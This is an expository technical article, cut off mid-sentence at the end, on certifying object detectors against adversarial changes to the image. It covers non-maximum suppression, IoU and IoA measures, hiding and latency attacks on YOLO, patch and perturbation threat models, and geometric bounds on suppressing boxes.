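# Certified robustness of object detectors under non-maximum suppression

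## How detectors choose their final boxes, and how attacks interfere

Object detection means finding the objects in an image and marking each one with a rectangle, called a bounding box, and a class label such as "car" or "person". The neural networks that do this propose many more boxes than there are objects. Most detectors therefore end with a filter called non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the box with the highest confidence score in a cluster and deletes boxes of the same class that overlap it too much.

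An attacker can exploit NMS to make the detector miss an object that the network has found. A change to the image may raise the confidence of a badly placed box above that of a well-placed one, and NMS then deletes the well-placed one. Research on certified robustness aims to rule out such failures by proving that a correct box, or one close enough to it, stays in the output for every image change in a specified set.

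### From the image to a list of candidates

Much of this research concerns YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of detectors that predict the positions and classes of objects in a single pass through the network. Other detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions of the image and then classify them. They also use NMS to remove duplicate boxes.

Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, split the YOLO pipeline into two stages. In the first, the network turns the image into a list of boxes. Each box has centre coordinates, a width, a height, a confidence score and a probability for each class, and is assigned the class with the highest probability. The number of boxes depends on the image's size, not its content. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, count 10,647 boxes for YOLOv3, which lays grids of 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52 cells over the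 image and predicts three boxes in every cell.

In YOLOv3, a box's confidence score is the network's estimate of the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by the box's highest class probability. An estimate of 0.8 and a class probability of 0.9 give a confidence of 0.72. The detector discards every box whose confidence is below a fixed threshold, ι. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) gives 0.25 as the usual default for YOLO models, while *AdROD* (2026), a paper on detectors for self-driving cars, uses 0.3. The remaining boxes go on to the second stage, NMS.

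### Measuring how much two boxes overlap

NMS needs a number for the overlap of two boxes. The standard one is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(a, b) = |a ∩ b| / |a ∪ b| = |a ∩ b| / (|a| + |b| − |a ∩ b|)

Here |a| is the area of box a. The value is 0 for boxes that do not touch and 1 for identical boxes, and the order of the two boxes makes no difference.

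IoU also determines whether a detection is correct. In each test image, a human annotator has drawn a ground-truth box g around the real object. An output box correctly detects that object if it has the right class and its IoU with g is at least the correctness threshold τ. Liu and colleagues use τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.7.

Some of the certification literature uses a more lenient measure, intersection over area (IoA), which divides by the area of the first box alone:

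IoA(a, b) = |a ∩ b| / |a|

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) uses IoA with the ground-truth box first, so IoA(g, b) is the share of the object's box that b covers. If an object fills a square of side 100 and the predicted box is a square of side 200 that contains it, the IoA is 1 because the prediction covers the whole object, but the IoU is only 10,000/40,000 = 0.25 because three quarters of the prediction is background. Since the union of two boxes is never smaller than either box, IoU never exceeds IoA, and a guarantee in terms of IoA is weaker than one in terms of IoU at the same threshold. Xiang and colleagues choose IoA because they want to know whether the detector notices the object at all, and even an oversized box around a pedestrian is a warning that somebody is there.

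### Greedy suppression, step by step

NMS is usually greedy, meaning it takes the best available box at each step and never revises the choice. It runs the following steps separately for each class.

1. Sort the boxes that passed ι by confidence.
2. Move the most confident box to the output.
3. Delete every remaining box whose IoU with that box is at least η, the suppression threshold.
4. Return to step 2 with the boxes that are left, and stop when there are none.

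Liu et al. and Shapira et al. both set η = 0.45, and *AdROD* uses 0.4. Variants of the procedure exist, and most software also caps the number of boxes, but proofs usually address the greedy version.

Three boxes of one class are enough to follow it by hand, with η = 0.45.

| Box | Horizontal extent | Vertical extent | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 | 0.9 |
| B | 10 to 110 | 0 to 100 | 0.8 |
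| C | 60 to 160 | 0 to 100 | 0.7 |

Non-maximum suppression outputs A first because it has the highest confidence. A and B overlap in a strip 90 wide and 100 high, an area of 9,000, and together they cover 11,000, so their IoU is 0.82 and B is deleted. A and C share 4,000 and cover 16,000, so their IoU is 0.25 and C stays. C is the only box left in the next round, so it is output too, and the detector reports two objects.

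B and C were not compared in this run because B had already been deleted. Their IoU is 5,000/15,000 = 0.33. Only a kept box can delete another, so the result is sensitive to the ranking. With η = 0.3, the output is still A and C. But if the confidence of B rises from 0.8 to 0.91, B is processed first and deletes both A (IoU 0.82) and C (IoU 0.33), leaving only B. If C marked a second object, that object is now missing from the output, although neither the position nor the confidence of C has changed.

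For a proof it is awkward to reason about a loop. Liu and colleagues instead characterise the output of NMS by three rules:

- Every box in the output has a confidence of at least ι.
- If a box has a confidence of at least ι and is missing from the output, then the output contains a box of the same class that is at least as confident and whose IoU with the missing box is at least η. This box is its suppressor.
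- Any two output boxes of the same class have an IoU below η.

In the example with η = 0.45, the set {A, C} obeys all of them. The set {B, C} does not, because A is missing and B's confidence is too low to suppress it. The set {A} also fails, because C is missing and A does not suppress it.

When all confidences differ, the rules allow exactly one output. Within each class, the output must include the most confident candidate, because no box can suppress it. By the last rule, the output must then exclude every candidate that overlaps that box by η or more. The most confident of the remaining candidates has no suppressor among the kept boxes, so it must be included too, and the same reasoning repeats until every candidate is decided. These are the steps of the greedy algorithm, so a proof can rely on the rules alone.

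The argument fails when overlapping boxes have the same confidence. If A and B both had a confidence of 0.9, then {A, C} and {B, C} would both obey the rules. PyTorch's widely used *nms* does not guarantee that a CPU and a GPU will choose the same box in that case. It also deletes a box only when the IoU exceeds the threshold, whereas the rules above also delete a box when the IoU equals the threshold. Exact equality is rare in practice, but a certificate is a claim about a particular filter, which has to match the one that runs.

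Most of what follows depends on the rule about suppressors. If a correct box passed ι but is missing from the output, the output must contain another box of the same class that is at least as confident and overlaps it by η or more. So the object cannot disappear at this step without leaving a box nearby, and the remaining problem is to determine how far from the object that box can be.

### What an attacker can do to the filter

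*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by outcome: objects vanish, objects appear where there are none, objects receive the wrong label, or the detector slows down. Certification mainly concerns vanishing objects. An attack that leaves a real object without a correct output box is a hiding attack, which Liu and colleagues call object disappearance.

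A hiding attack can work without NMS, by pushing the confidence of every correct box below ι, moving the boxes off the object, or changing their class. An attack through NMS is easier to overlook because the network can still output the correct box unchanged. Suppose that A in the example fits a real object exactly, and that there is a fourth box, D, which spans 35 to 135 horizontally and 0 to 100 vertically. Its IoU with A is 6,500/13,500 = 0.48. If the attacker raises the confidence of D to 0.95, NMS selects D first and deletes A, along with B and C, whose IoU with D is 0.6 each. Although two correct boxes, A and B, entered NMS with high confidence, only D remains. Its IoU with the object is 0.48, so at τ = 0.5 the object counts as missed.

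Wang and colleagues showed a different failure in 2019 with an attack called Daedalus. NMS identifies duplicates only by their overlap, and Daedalus makes the network output many confident boxes that have shrunk until they barely overlap. NMS therefore keeps them, and the output fills with tiny false detections. Against YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet, they reported a false-positive rate of up to 99.9% and a mean average precision, the standard accuracy score for detectors, of 0. They also carried out the attack physically with printed posters. Daedalus is usually described as an attack that creates false positives, but shrunken boxes can also hide an object. A box inside the ground-truth box with a tenth of its area has an IoU of 0.1 with it, so an object can have dozens of these boxes on top of it and still lack a correct one.

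In 2022, Shapira and colleagues attacked the detector's speed. The network does the same amount of computation for every image of a given size, but the work of NMS grows with the number of boxes that pass ι. Their attack, Phantom Sponges, is a single pattern that can be added to any image in a stream. It is designed to send many phantom candidates to NMS while preserving the real detections. The pattern raised processing time by 45%, and the detector still found 77% of the original objects. In a test on video, the frame rate fell from about 40 to about 16 per second. The two aims conflict. When the researchers stopped trying to preserve the real objects, 19,200 candidates reached NMS and only 18% of those objects were still detected.

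In the worst case, no box deletes any other, and NMS makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n candidates. For 19,200 candidates, that is about 184 million comparisons, though a graphics card can make many of them at once. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, describe the running time as roughly quadratic. Shapira and colleagues put the worst-case running time at the factorial of the number of candidates, which is too high.

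It is doubtful that the slowdown matters much outside the laboratory. In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis and colleagues re-examined Daedalus, Phantom Sponges and two related attacks and concluded that they have very limited effects in realistic deployments. According to Gu and colleagues' summary, the attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes, the universal patterns failed on a new dataset, and each of three defences removed the surplus output boxes. With NMS on a graphics card, the number of candidates needed to exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds was unattainable. Gu and colleagues caution that this last finding rests on timings of NMS with synthetic boxes, not on timings of every attack on every device. The re-evaluation also does not settle anything about hiding, which involves losing a correct box rather than slowing NMS or adding surplus boxes.

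Some recent detectors, including YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, do not use NMS, so a suppressor cannot delete any of their boxes. However, *TrackFlood* (2026) reports that the overload then moves to the tracker, the program that follows objects from frame to frame.

### Small changes everywhere, or any change in one place

A proof requires a threat model, which defines what the attacker may do to the image. The literature on detectors has two main kinds.

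In one kind of attack, the attacker may alter every pixel, but only slightly. The altered image x′ must satisfy ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original, the bars denote a measure of distance and ε is a small budget. If the measure is the largest change to any single value, ε = 1/255 lets each value move by at most one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Each change is small, but a colour image of 640 × 640 pixels has about 1.2 million values, and the attacker may choose the direction of the step for each one. Liu and colleagues test their method with budgets of 1/255 and 2/255.

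The other kind is the adversarial patch, a confined region whose pixels the attacker sets freely. Xiang and colleagues write the altered image as

x′ = x ⊙ r + x″ ⊙ (1 − r)

where r is 0 inside the patch and 1 elsewhere, x″ is whatever the attacker likes, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the patch the image stays as it was. A square patch that takes up 1% of the same 640 × 640 image measures 64 × 64 pixels. Somebody can print such a patch and stick it on a wall or a shirt, which makes it the more plausible threat to a camera in the street. The patch need not touch the object, either: Xiang and colleagues consider patches over the victim object, close to it and far away from it. The division is not perfectly clean, since *AdROD* also lists semi-transparent overlays that an attacker projects or places over a whole object.

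A guarantee against faint changes to the whole image does not cover patches, and a guarantee against patches does not cover faint changes. A patch can turn a pixel from black to white, far beyond a budget of 2/255, while a faint change to the whole image extends beyond any patch region. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* that methods developed against faint changes, such as denoising and rescaling, are less effective against patches because nothing restricts what a patch may contain. However, a defender can cover up a patch, which is not possible with a change to every pixel because the cover would hide the whole image.

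### Why surviving known attacks is weaker than a proof

Researchers usually evaluate a defence by attacking it and counting the failures. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) calls performance against a set of known attacks empirical robustness, and what can be proved under a stated threat model certified robustness. A successful attack produces an image x′ on which the detector fails, which proves that the detector is not robust for that object. If the attack fails, such an image may still exist, because there are too many possible images for any search to check. A certificate covers every image the threat model allows, including those that no existing attack would find.

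Tests can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it. Certificates can only underestimate it, because the proof technique may be too coarse to certify an object that no permitted attack can hide. The true share of such objects lies between the certified share and the share measured by testing.

Tests can greatly overestimate robustness, as the history of defences for image classifiers shows. Many defences that looked strong failed once somebody designed an adaptive attack, meaning one made with that defence in mind. Often the defence had only made the network's gradients useless to existing attacks, which follow them to find a perturbation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner concluded in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that a strong defence must withstand future attacks within its threat model as well as existing ones. They suggest running many attacks and scoring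 each image by the most damaging one, which is a better test but still covers only the attacks the tester ran. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls an evaluation without adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

Zheng and colleagues compared 11 patch defences, nine empirical and two certified, on the detection of people. Under one strong attack with a single patch, an undefended YOLOv3 had an average precision of 32.2%. NutNet, an empirical defence, raised this to 87.4%, while the certified defences DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker raised it to 68.5% and 69.2%. However, adaptive attacks substantially bypassed several of the empirical defences in the same benchmark, including SAC, which they defeated easily. PAD, another empirical defence, held up well, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of computing useful gradients through its large segmentation model.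 Later attacks may overcome that difficulty.

The 69.2% for ObjectSeeker is only a test result. Its certificate gives a separate figure called certified recall, which is the share of ground-truth objects for which the proof succeeds. No attack within the threat model can push the detector's performance below this figure, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. The guarantee does not apply outside the threat model, so a proof for one patch of a given size does not cover two patches or a larger one. Xiang and colleagues point out that nobody can certify a detector against an attacker of unknown and unlimited capability.

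*LipSSD* (2026) limits how much the outputs of parts of a detector can change in response to changes in their inputs. Many certificates also use such limits, but *LipSSD* claims only empirical robustness. A detector produces a variable number of boxes, each with coordinates and class scores, and then filters them with a threshold and NMS. A bound on how much the network's raw outputs can change therefore does not by itself determine which boxes remain.

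## Stating what is to be certified

The same percentage of certified objects can mean different things in two papers. Papers differ in the conditions and sets of images they use, in how large a role chance plays in the proof, and in whether they certify a single box or the whole output.

### What counts as finding the object

Liu and colleagues use the IoU criterion for a correct box. Write C for the set of permitted images, F for the network and N for NMS, so that N(F(x′)) is the set of boxes left at the end. Let m(b) be 1 if box b has the object's class and 0 otherwise. The object disappears if C contains an image x′ for which

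max { m(b) · IoU(b, g) : b ∈ N(F(x′)) } < τ

The maximum over an empty set counts as 0, so the object also disappears when the detector outputs nothing. A certificate against disappearance is a proof of the opposite:

for every x′ ∈ C there is a box b ∈ N(F(x′)) with m(b) = 1 and IoU(b, g) ≥ τ

The box b may differ from one image to the next. If one candidate box fits the object under some changes and a neighbouring box fits it under all the others, the detector always detects the object, even though neither box fits under every change.

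The more lenient condition is that IoA(g, b) exceeds τ, often with τ = 0, so that any overlap is enough. For example, if an object fills a 100 × 100 pixel square and the predicted box is the same size but 90 pixels too far to the right, they overlap in a 10 × 100 strip. The IoA is 0.1 and the IoU is 1,000/19,000 ≈ 0.05, so the box passes the IoA test at τ = 0 but fails any IoU test in common use.

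A box that fills the whole image also satisfies the IoA condition, though Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that it reveals only that an object of some class is present, not where it is. Under this condition, a certified alarm is as good as a certified detection, because a defence that can only raise an alarm could output one image-sized box for every class whenever it does so, and this would count as detecting every object. Doing the same on ordinary images would ruin its precision, which researchers measure there with IoU.

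The argument for IoA is that a patch may cover part of the object. A detector will then tend to draw a box around only the visible part, and that box can be too small to pass an IoU test. Xiang and colleagues certify IoU with a variant of ObjectSeeker, but only for patches far from the object. With the YOLOR detector on PASCAL VOC, a standard dataset with 20 classes, certified recall for such patches is 58.9% under IoA at τ = 0 and 48.3% under IoU at τ = 0.5.

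The right condition depends on how the system uses the box. A car that brakes for anything in its path needs only a rough box, but a system that estimates an object's distance from the size of its box needs a more accurate one. *VerifIoU* (2024), a paper on detecting runways from aircraft, leaves open which threshold such a system should have to meet, and at what distance.

### Which changes to the image

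Small changes to the whole image need a measure of size. The budgets of 1/255 and 2/255 from the previous section limit the largest change to any single value. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead limits the Euclidean length of the change, ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. One of its budgets is 0.36. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this budget allows an attacker to move one value by about 92 brightness levels. Spread evenly over the 1.2 million values of a 640 × 640 colour image, it moves each value by less than a tenth of a level. Moving every value by 1/255 produces a Euclidean length of 4.3, twelve times the budget. Neither type of budget allows every change that the other allows, so a certificate for one does not cover the other.

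For patches, position matters most. Xiang and colleagues call a patch far if its distance from the object exceeds 10% of the image's height vertically and 10% of its width horizontally. A patch with any pixel inside the object's box is an over-patch, and any other patch is close. Certified recall was the same when the patch could be anywhere as when only over-patches were allowed, so over-patches are the hardest case. Some of them are impossible to defend against because they cover the whole object. In COCO, 47.2% of the objects are smaller than 1% of the image, and a patch of that size can cover many of them. In VOC, the share is 9.7%.

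A certificate for a set of changes also holds for every subset. A proof for all square patches occupying 1% of the image covers any circular patch that fits inside such a square. It also covers patches that someone could print, because it allows any pixel values. The certificate is therefore stricter than necessary against a physical attacker, and it may fail for objects that no printed patch could hide.

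Rotations and shifts need their own perturbation set. A one-pixel shift can turn black into white along every sharp edge, far exceeding a budget of 2/255, although the picture looks the same. The set is still simple to describe, because an angle and two offsets determine the change. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) concerns a wider family, the distortions of a flat scene when the camera moves. The object moves with the image, so a proof for a detector has to compare the output with a ground-truth box that moves too.

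Describing random noise, such as that from a camera sensor, requires a probability distribution as well as a set of possible changes. We can then ask how often the detector fails, not only whether it can.

### How much is left to chance

Certificates for detectors come with four kinds of guarantee.

| Guarantee | Detector | What it covers | Part played by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The original, or one with a defence built around it | Every change in the set | None |
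| Smoothing | A smoothed version | Every change in the set | The computed bounds may be wrong, with a small known probability |
| PAC | The original | All but a small share of changes, under a chosen distribution | The sample may mislead, with a small known probability |
| Conformal | The original, with adjusted output | New images like those in a calibration set | The error rate holds only on average |

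A deterministic guarantee is desirable against an attacker, but it can take a lot of computation and memory. Liu and colleagues point out that exact verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, a common component that replaces negative values with zero. They estimate that even basic methods of bounding the output may need more than 5,000 GB of memory for a YOLO network with 640 × 640 inputs. ObjectSeeker obtains deterministic guarantees for full-sized detectors by masking out the patch, without analysing the network's interior.

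Chiang and colleagues build a smoothed detector that runs the original on many noisy copies of the image and takes medians of the results. The guarantee covers every change to the image below the budget, and it is probabilistic only because the computation uses a finite number of noisy copies. The proof does not apply to the original detector, so anyone who wants the guarantee must deploy the smoothed one.

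PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Liu and colleagues leave the detector as it is and show, with confidence at least 1 − β, that

P(N(F(x′)) contains a correct box) ≥ 1 − α

where x′ is a random draw from C. The two error rates do different jobs: α is the share of changed images on which the detector may fail, and β is the risk that an unlucky sample has made the detector look better than it is.

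An attack can exist even when α is very small. Suppose a box's confidence were the sum of the image's 1.2 million values, each multiplied by the same weight w. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the harmful direction changes the sum by 1.2 million times wε. If every value instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically moves by about √1,200,000 ≈ 1,100 times wε. The attack is roughly 1,100 times as strong as typical noise, and no feasible number of random samples would include a change close to that size. Real networks are not simple sums, but the example shows why a PAC guarantee is much better suited to sensor noise than to an adversary.

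### Guarantees from calibration data

Conformal prediction instead adjusts a detector's output until the error rate on new images is acceptable. It requires no knowledge of the network, but it does require a calibration set of n labelled images not used in training.

Suppose the adjustment is a margin of λ pixels around every predicted box. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the error on calibration image i, which lies between 0 and B and never rises as the margin grows. The method picks the smallest λ for which

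(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B stands for the new image, whose error is unknown and might be the largest possible. With 999 calibration images, an error that is either 0 or 1, and α = 0.1, the margin grows until at most 99 of the calibration images still fail. If the new image is drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration images, its expected error is at most 0.1.

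In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) tune two other settings along with the margin: the confidence threshold and the number of class labels attached to each box. They tune the threshold first because it determines which boxes are enlarged and labelled. They then calibrate the margin and the number of labels with a threshold slightly stricter than the one they deploy, so the deployed detector keeps at least as many boxes as the calibration assumed. Because the settings are tuned in sequence, the tolerated error for the margin must be at least the tolerated error for the threshold plus B/(n + 1). For a joint guarantee on boxes and labels, the tolerated error is the sum of the tolerated errors for each.

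Andéol and colleagues treat NMS as part of the detector. If NMS deletes a correct box in a calibration image, the method registers only a poor fit from the nearest remaining box, and a wider margin can compensate for it. The enlarged box should contain the object, which means an IoA of 1, so oversized boxes are acceptable here too. Surplus boxes are not penalized either, because the error must not rise when a lower threshold lets more boxes through.

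The guarantee covers the expected error, averaged over all possible calibration sets and new images, rather than the worst case. Andéol and colleagues state that it need not hold for a particular calibration set or image. It also assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the clean calibration images, which is not true of images with an adversarial patch. The detector could fail on every patched image without contradicting the theorem.

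### From one box to the whole output

*VerifIoU* proves "single box stability", meaning that the predicted box around the runway stays close enough to the true one under every permitted change. This is not sufficient for a detector with NMS, because the proof would also have to show that the box always keeps its class and a confidence of at least ι, and that no badly placed box can suppress it. In the earlier example, D suppressed box A even though A never moved. Single-box stability is also not necessary, because another box may replace the first one if it drifts.

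The paper leaves NMS to future work. *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2024) does not formalise it either and restricts its proofs to one object and one predicted box. No other box can suppress that one, so the proofs are complete for the small networks tested, but they would not be for YOLOv3, which has 10,647 candidate boxes. Chiang and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the entire detector, including NMS, as a black box and certifying its output boxes.

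For images with several objects, Elboher and colleagues write down three properties, though they do not prove them at that scale:

- No missed objects: every ground-truth box has an output box whose IoU with it exceeds τ.
- No misclassified objects: the same, and the output box also has the right class.
- No false boxes: every output box has a ground-truth box of its class whose IoU with it exceeds τ.

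They add conditions on the number of boxes. To rule out missed objects, for instance, they require at least as many output boxes as objects, which excludes the case where one box is the only output for two overlapping objects. This condition is crude, since a stray box elsewhere in the image would be enough to satisfy it in that case.

A detector could satisfy a certificate against missed objects while covering the image in false boxes. Some certificates also ignore the label, which makes certification slightly easier. For ObjectSeeker with far patches on VOC, ignoring the label raises certified recall from 58.9% to 61.9%. Whether the label matters depends on the use. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist should still stop, but it may predict the wrong path for them.

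Deterministic guarantees for single objects extend directly to a whole image, because if each object is still detected under every permitted change, they all are. But PAC guarantees weaken when combined across objects. If each of ten objects may be missed in up to 1% of the changed images, at least one may be missed in up to 10% of those images.

### Certified recall and certified average precision

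Certified recall, the share of objects for which the proof succeeds, is the usual summary of a deterministic certificate. It is conservative for a whole dataset because the proof covers the worst patch for each object separately, whereas a single real patch cannot be in the worst position for every object in an image.

Certified recall depends heavily on the confidence threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector outputs more boxes, so it finds more objects and the proof has more boxes to use, but more of the boxes are wrong. Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall rises with clean recall, the share of objects the detector finds without an attack. They therefore compare defences at a fixed clean recall of 0.8 for VOC and 0.6 for COCO. On VOC, precision starts to drop quickly once clean recall exceeds 0.8.

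Comparing detectors at the same confidence threshold would be unfair, because their scores are distributed differently. For example, most boxes from a YOLO model may score below 0.95, while most from Faster R-CNN score above it. Suppose that, at the same threshold, one detector has a clean recall of 60% and a certified recall of 45%, while another has a clean recall of 90% and a certified recall of 50%. The second detector's certified recall is higher, but it is only 56% of its clean recall, compared with 75% for the first.

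Comparing certified recall at equal clean recall can still be misleading, because clean precision may differ. ObjectSeeker, for example, has a separate confidence threshold for boxes found on masked images, and lowering it raises certified recall but lowers clean precision. Readers therefore need to see clean precision, or clean average precision, next to the certified figure.

Average precision accounts for both missed objects and false boxes. Precision is the share of output boxes that are correct, and average precision is its mean over different levels of recall as the confidence threshold varies. Chiang and colleagues report a certified version, in which a box counts as correct only if its IoU with the ground truth stays above τ even at the worst position within the proven bounds. Because this score already averages over thresholds, the natural comparison is with clean average precision,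 but single points on the certified curve still need to be compared at equal clean recall. Average precision is also harder to certify than recall, because a true lower bound on precision under attack requires a limit on how many false boxes the attacker can add, and a proof that no object disappears does not provide that limit.

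## How far a suppressing box can lie from the object

In the first example of a hiding attack, box D deleted box A, which fitted the object exactly, and D's IoU with the object was 0.48. Any box that deletes A must have an IoU of at least η = 0.45 with A, and therefore with the object, so the attacker could not have lowered this value below 0.45. Detectors rarely fit an object exactly. When the deleted box is only approximate, the suppressing box's IoU with the object can fall below η, but simple geometry limits how far.

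Let g be the ground-truth box, m a good box of the same class that is certain to enter NMS, and s a box that deletes m. Greedy NMS keeps a box before using it to delete others (as in the short program in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026), so s is in the output. If s overlaps g well enough, s is also a correct detection, and losing m does no harm.

It is therefore enough to find the smallest overlap between s and g, given that s overlaps m enough to delete it. In the proofs below, the attacker can freely choose the position, size and confidence of s, and m \ g is the part of m outside g.

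### How much of the object the suppressor covers

The simplest bound uses IoA. In the main version of ObjectSeeker, Xiang and colleagues use a filter that deletes m when IoA(m, s) exceeds η, meaning that s covers more than a share η of m. They prove that in this case

IoA(g, s) > (η|m| − |m \ g|) / |g|

The part of m that s covers has an area of more than η|m|. At most |m \ g| of that area can lie outside the object, so the rest must lie inside it. In symbols:

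|g ∩ s| ≥ |g ∩ m ∩ s| = |m ∩ s| − |(m ∩ s) \ g| ≥ |m ∩ s| − |m \ g| > η|m| − |m \ g|

Dividing by |g| gives the bound.

For example, if an object fills a square with sides of 100 pixels and a corner at the origin, then g = [0, 100] × [0, 100]. Suppose the detector places a box of the right size five pixels too far to the left, so that m = [−5, 95] × [0, 100]. Then |m| is 10,000 and |m \ g| is 500. With η = 0.6, any box that deletes m covers more than 5,500/10,000 = 55% of the object. With η = 0.45, it covers more than 40%.

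If any overlap counts as a detection (τ = 0), the bound needs to be at least zero, so m qualifies if at most a share η of its area lies outside the object g. It does not have to cover much of g. For example, a box that exactly fits the left half of g has no area outside g, so with η = 0.6 the bound is 0.6 × 5,000/10,000 = 0.3 and the box qualifies.

The IoA bound also holds for ordinary NMS, with "at least" in place of "more than". IoU never exceeds IoA, so a box whose IoU with m is at least η covers at least a fraction η of m.

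A filter that deletes boxes by IoA, however, gives no useful guarantee on IoU, because a box that fills the whole image covers all of m and can delete m.

### How well the suppressor fits the object

Ordinary NMS deletes m only if IoU(m, s) is at least η, which limits the size of s as well as its position. The bound is then

IoU(g, s) ≥ (η|m| − |m \ g|) / |m ∪ g|

The numerator is the same as before, but the denominator is now the area that m and g cover together. The proof has to allow for u, the area of the part of s outside both m and g.

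1. The union of m and s contains all of m and this outside part, so |m ∪ s| ≥ |m| + u. Since IoU(m, s) ≥ η, it follows that |m ∩ s| ≥ η(|m| + u).
2. As in the IoA proof, at most |m \ g| of this overlap lies outside the object, so |g ∩ s| ≥ η(|m| + u) − |m \ g|.
3. The union of g and s lies within the union of all three boxes, so |g ∪ s| ≤ |m ∪ g| + u.

Dividing the second line by the third gives

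IoU(g, s) ≥ (η|m| − |m \ g| + ηu) / (|m ∪ g| + u)

Now write L for the claimed bound, (η|m| − |m \ g|) / |m ∪ g|. The right-hand side equals

(L · |m ∪ g| + η · u) / (|m ∪ g| + u)

which is a weighted average of L and η. Since |m| is at most |m ∪ g|, L is at most η. The average is therefore at least L, which proves the bound. If the numerator is negative at any point, the claim holds anyway because an IoU cannot be negative.

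Xiang and colleagues prove the same bound for a variant of ObjectSeeker that filters by IoU. In the notation used here, their formula is

(η|m ∩ g| − (1 − η)|m \ g|) / |m ∪ g|

The two expressions agree because |m| = |m ∩ g| + |m \ g|. Their inequality differs in being strict, because their filter deletes a box only when the IoU exceeds η, and they also replace a negative bound with zero. Their proof is also different, constructing the worst s region by region. This s includes all of m outside the object, none of the object outside m, nothing outside both, and just enough of m ∩ g to reach the threshold.

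In the example, m and g together cover 10,500. With η = 0.6 the bound is

(6,000 − 500) / 10,500 = 0.524

The box s = [−5, 55] × [0, 100] attains the bound, so no higher bound is possible for this m and η. This box is the left 60% of m, so IoU(m, s) is exactly 0.6. Its intersection with the object has area 5,500 and their union has area 10,500, so IoU(g, s) is 0.524.

With η = 0.45, a common setting, the bound falls to (4,500 − 500)/10,500 = 0.381. The box [−5, 40] × [0, 100], which is the left 45% of m, attains this bound.

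Dividing the formula through by |m ∪ g| makes the effect of each kind of error visible. Let a be the share of the union that belongs to the object but that m misses, and c the share where m sticks out of the object. The bound is then

η(1 − a) − c

Each percentage point of the union that the box misses lowers the bound by η of a point, while each percentage point that lies outside the object lowers it by a full point. A box that is too small therefore gives a better guarantee than a box that is too large but has the same IoU with the object. For example, [0, 80] × [0, 100] and [0, 125] × [0, 100] both have an IoU of 0.8 with g. With η = 0.6, the bound is 0.48 for the smaller box and 0.40 for the larger one.

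Even when m fits the object perfectly, the bound is only η, so it can never certify a correctness threshold τ above η.

### A coarser bound from the triangle inequality

The area bound requires the position of m relative to g. Sometimes only IoU(m, g), or a lower limit on it, is available. In that case there is a simpler bound:

IoU(g, s) ≥ IoU(m, g) + η − 1

It follows from a property of the Jaccard distance, 1 − IoU, named after Paul Jaccard, who introduced the underlying index in 1901 to compare the plants of different places. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two sets is never longer than a detour through a third:

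1 − IoU(g, s) ≤ (1 − IoU(g, m)) + (1 − IoU(m, s))

Since IoU(m, s) is at least η, the last bracket is at most 1 − η, and rearranging gives the coarse bound.

Kosub (2016), in *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance*, proves the inequality for finite sets and notes that it holds for any set measure, including area. He cites Marczewski and Steinhaus (1958), *On a certain distance of sets and the corresponding distance of functions*, for the general form. Vision researchers already rely on this property in evaluation. *How Trustworthy are Performance Evaluations for Basic Vision Tasks?* (2020) uses 1 − IoU as a distance between arbitrary shapes, and *TGOSPA Metric Parameters Selection and Evaluation for Visual Multi-object Tracking* (2024) uses it for bounding boxes.

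A short proof is due to Gilbert, who in 1972 simplified an argument that Levandowsky and Winter had published a year earlier. Bădică and Bădică (2026), in *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices*, give a general version. For boxes it runs as follows. Let t be the area that g, m and s cover together. Since t is at least as large as the union of any two of them,

1 − IoU(g, s) ≤ (t − |g ∩ s|) / t

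1 − IoU(g, m) ≥ (|g ∪ m| − |g ∩ m|) / t

1 − IoU(m, s) ≥ (|m ∪ s| − |m ∩ s|) / t

So it is enough to show that

t − |g ∩ s| ≤ (|g ∪ m| − |g ∩ m|) + (|m ∪ s| − |m ∩ s|)

The left side is the area of all points that lie in at least one of the three boxes but not in both g and s. The brackets on the right are the area of the points in exactly one of g and m, and the area of the points in exactly one of m and s. A point counted in neither bracket lies in all three boxes or in none of them, and the left side excludes both cases. Every point counted on the left is therefore counted at least once on the right, which proves the inequality.

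Rectangles can attain the coarse bound. For example, let m = [0, 100] × [0, 100], g = [0, 80] × [0, 100] and s = [40, 100] × [0, 100], so that g and s lie at opposite ends of m and together cover it. Then IoU(m, g) is 0.8 and IoU(m, s) is 0.6. The boxes g and s overlap in a strip 40 wide, so their IoU is 0.4, which equals 0.8 + 0.6 − 1. The same construction works for any two IoUs that add up to at least 1, so improving the coarse bound requires more information than the two IoUs.

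The area bound does use more, and some algebra shows how much it gains:

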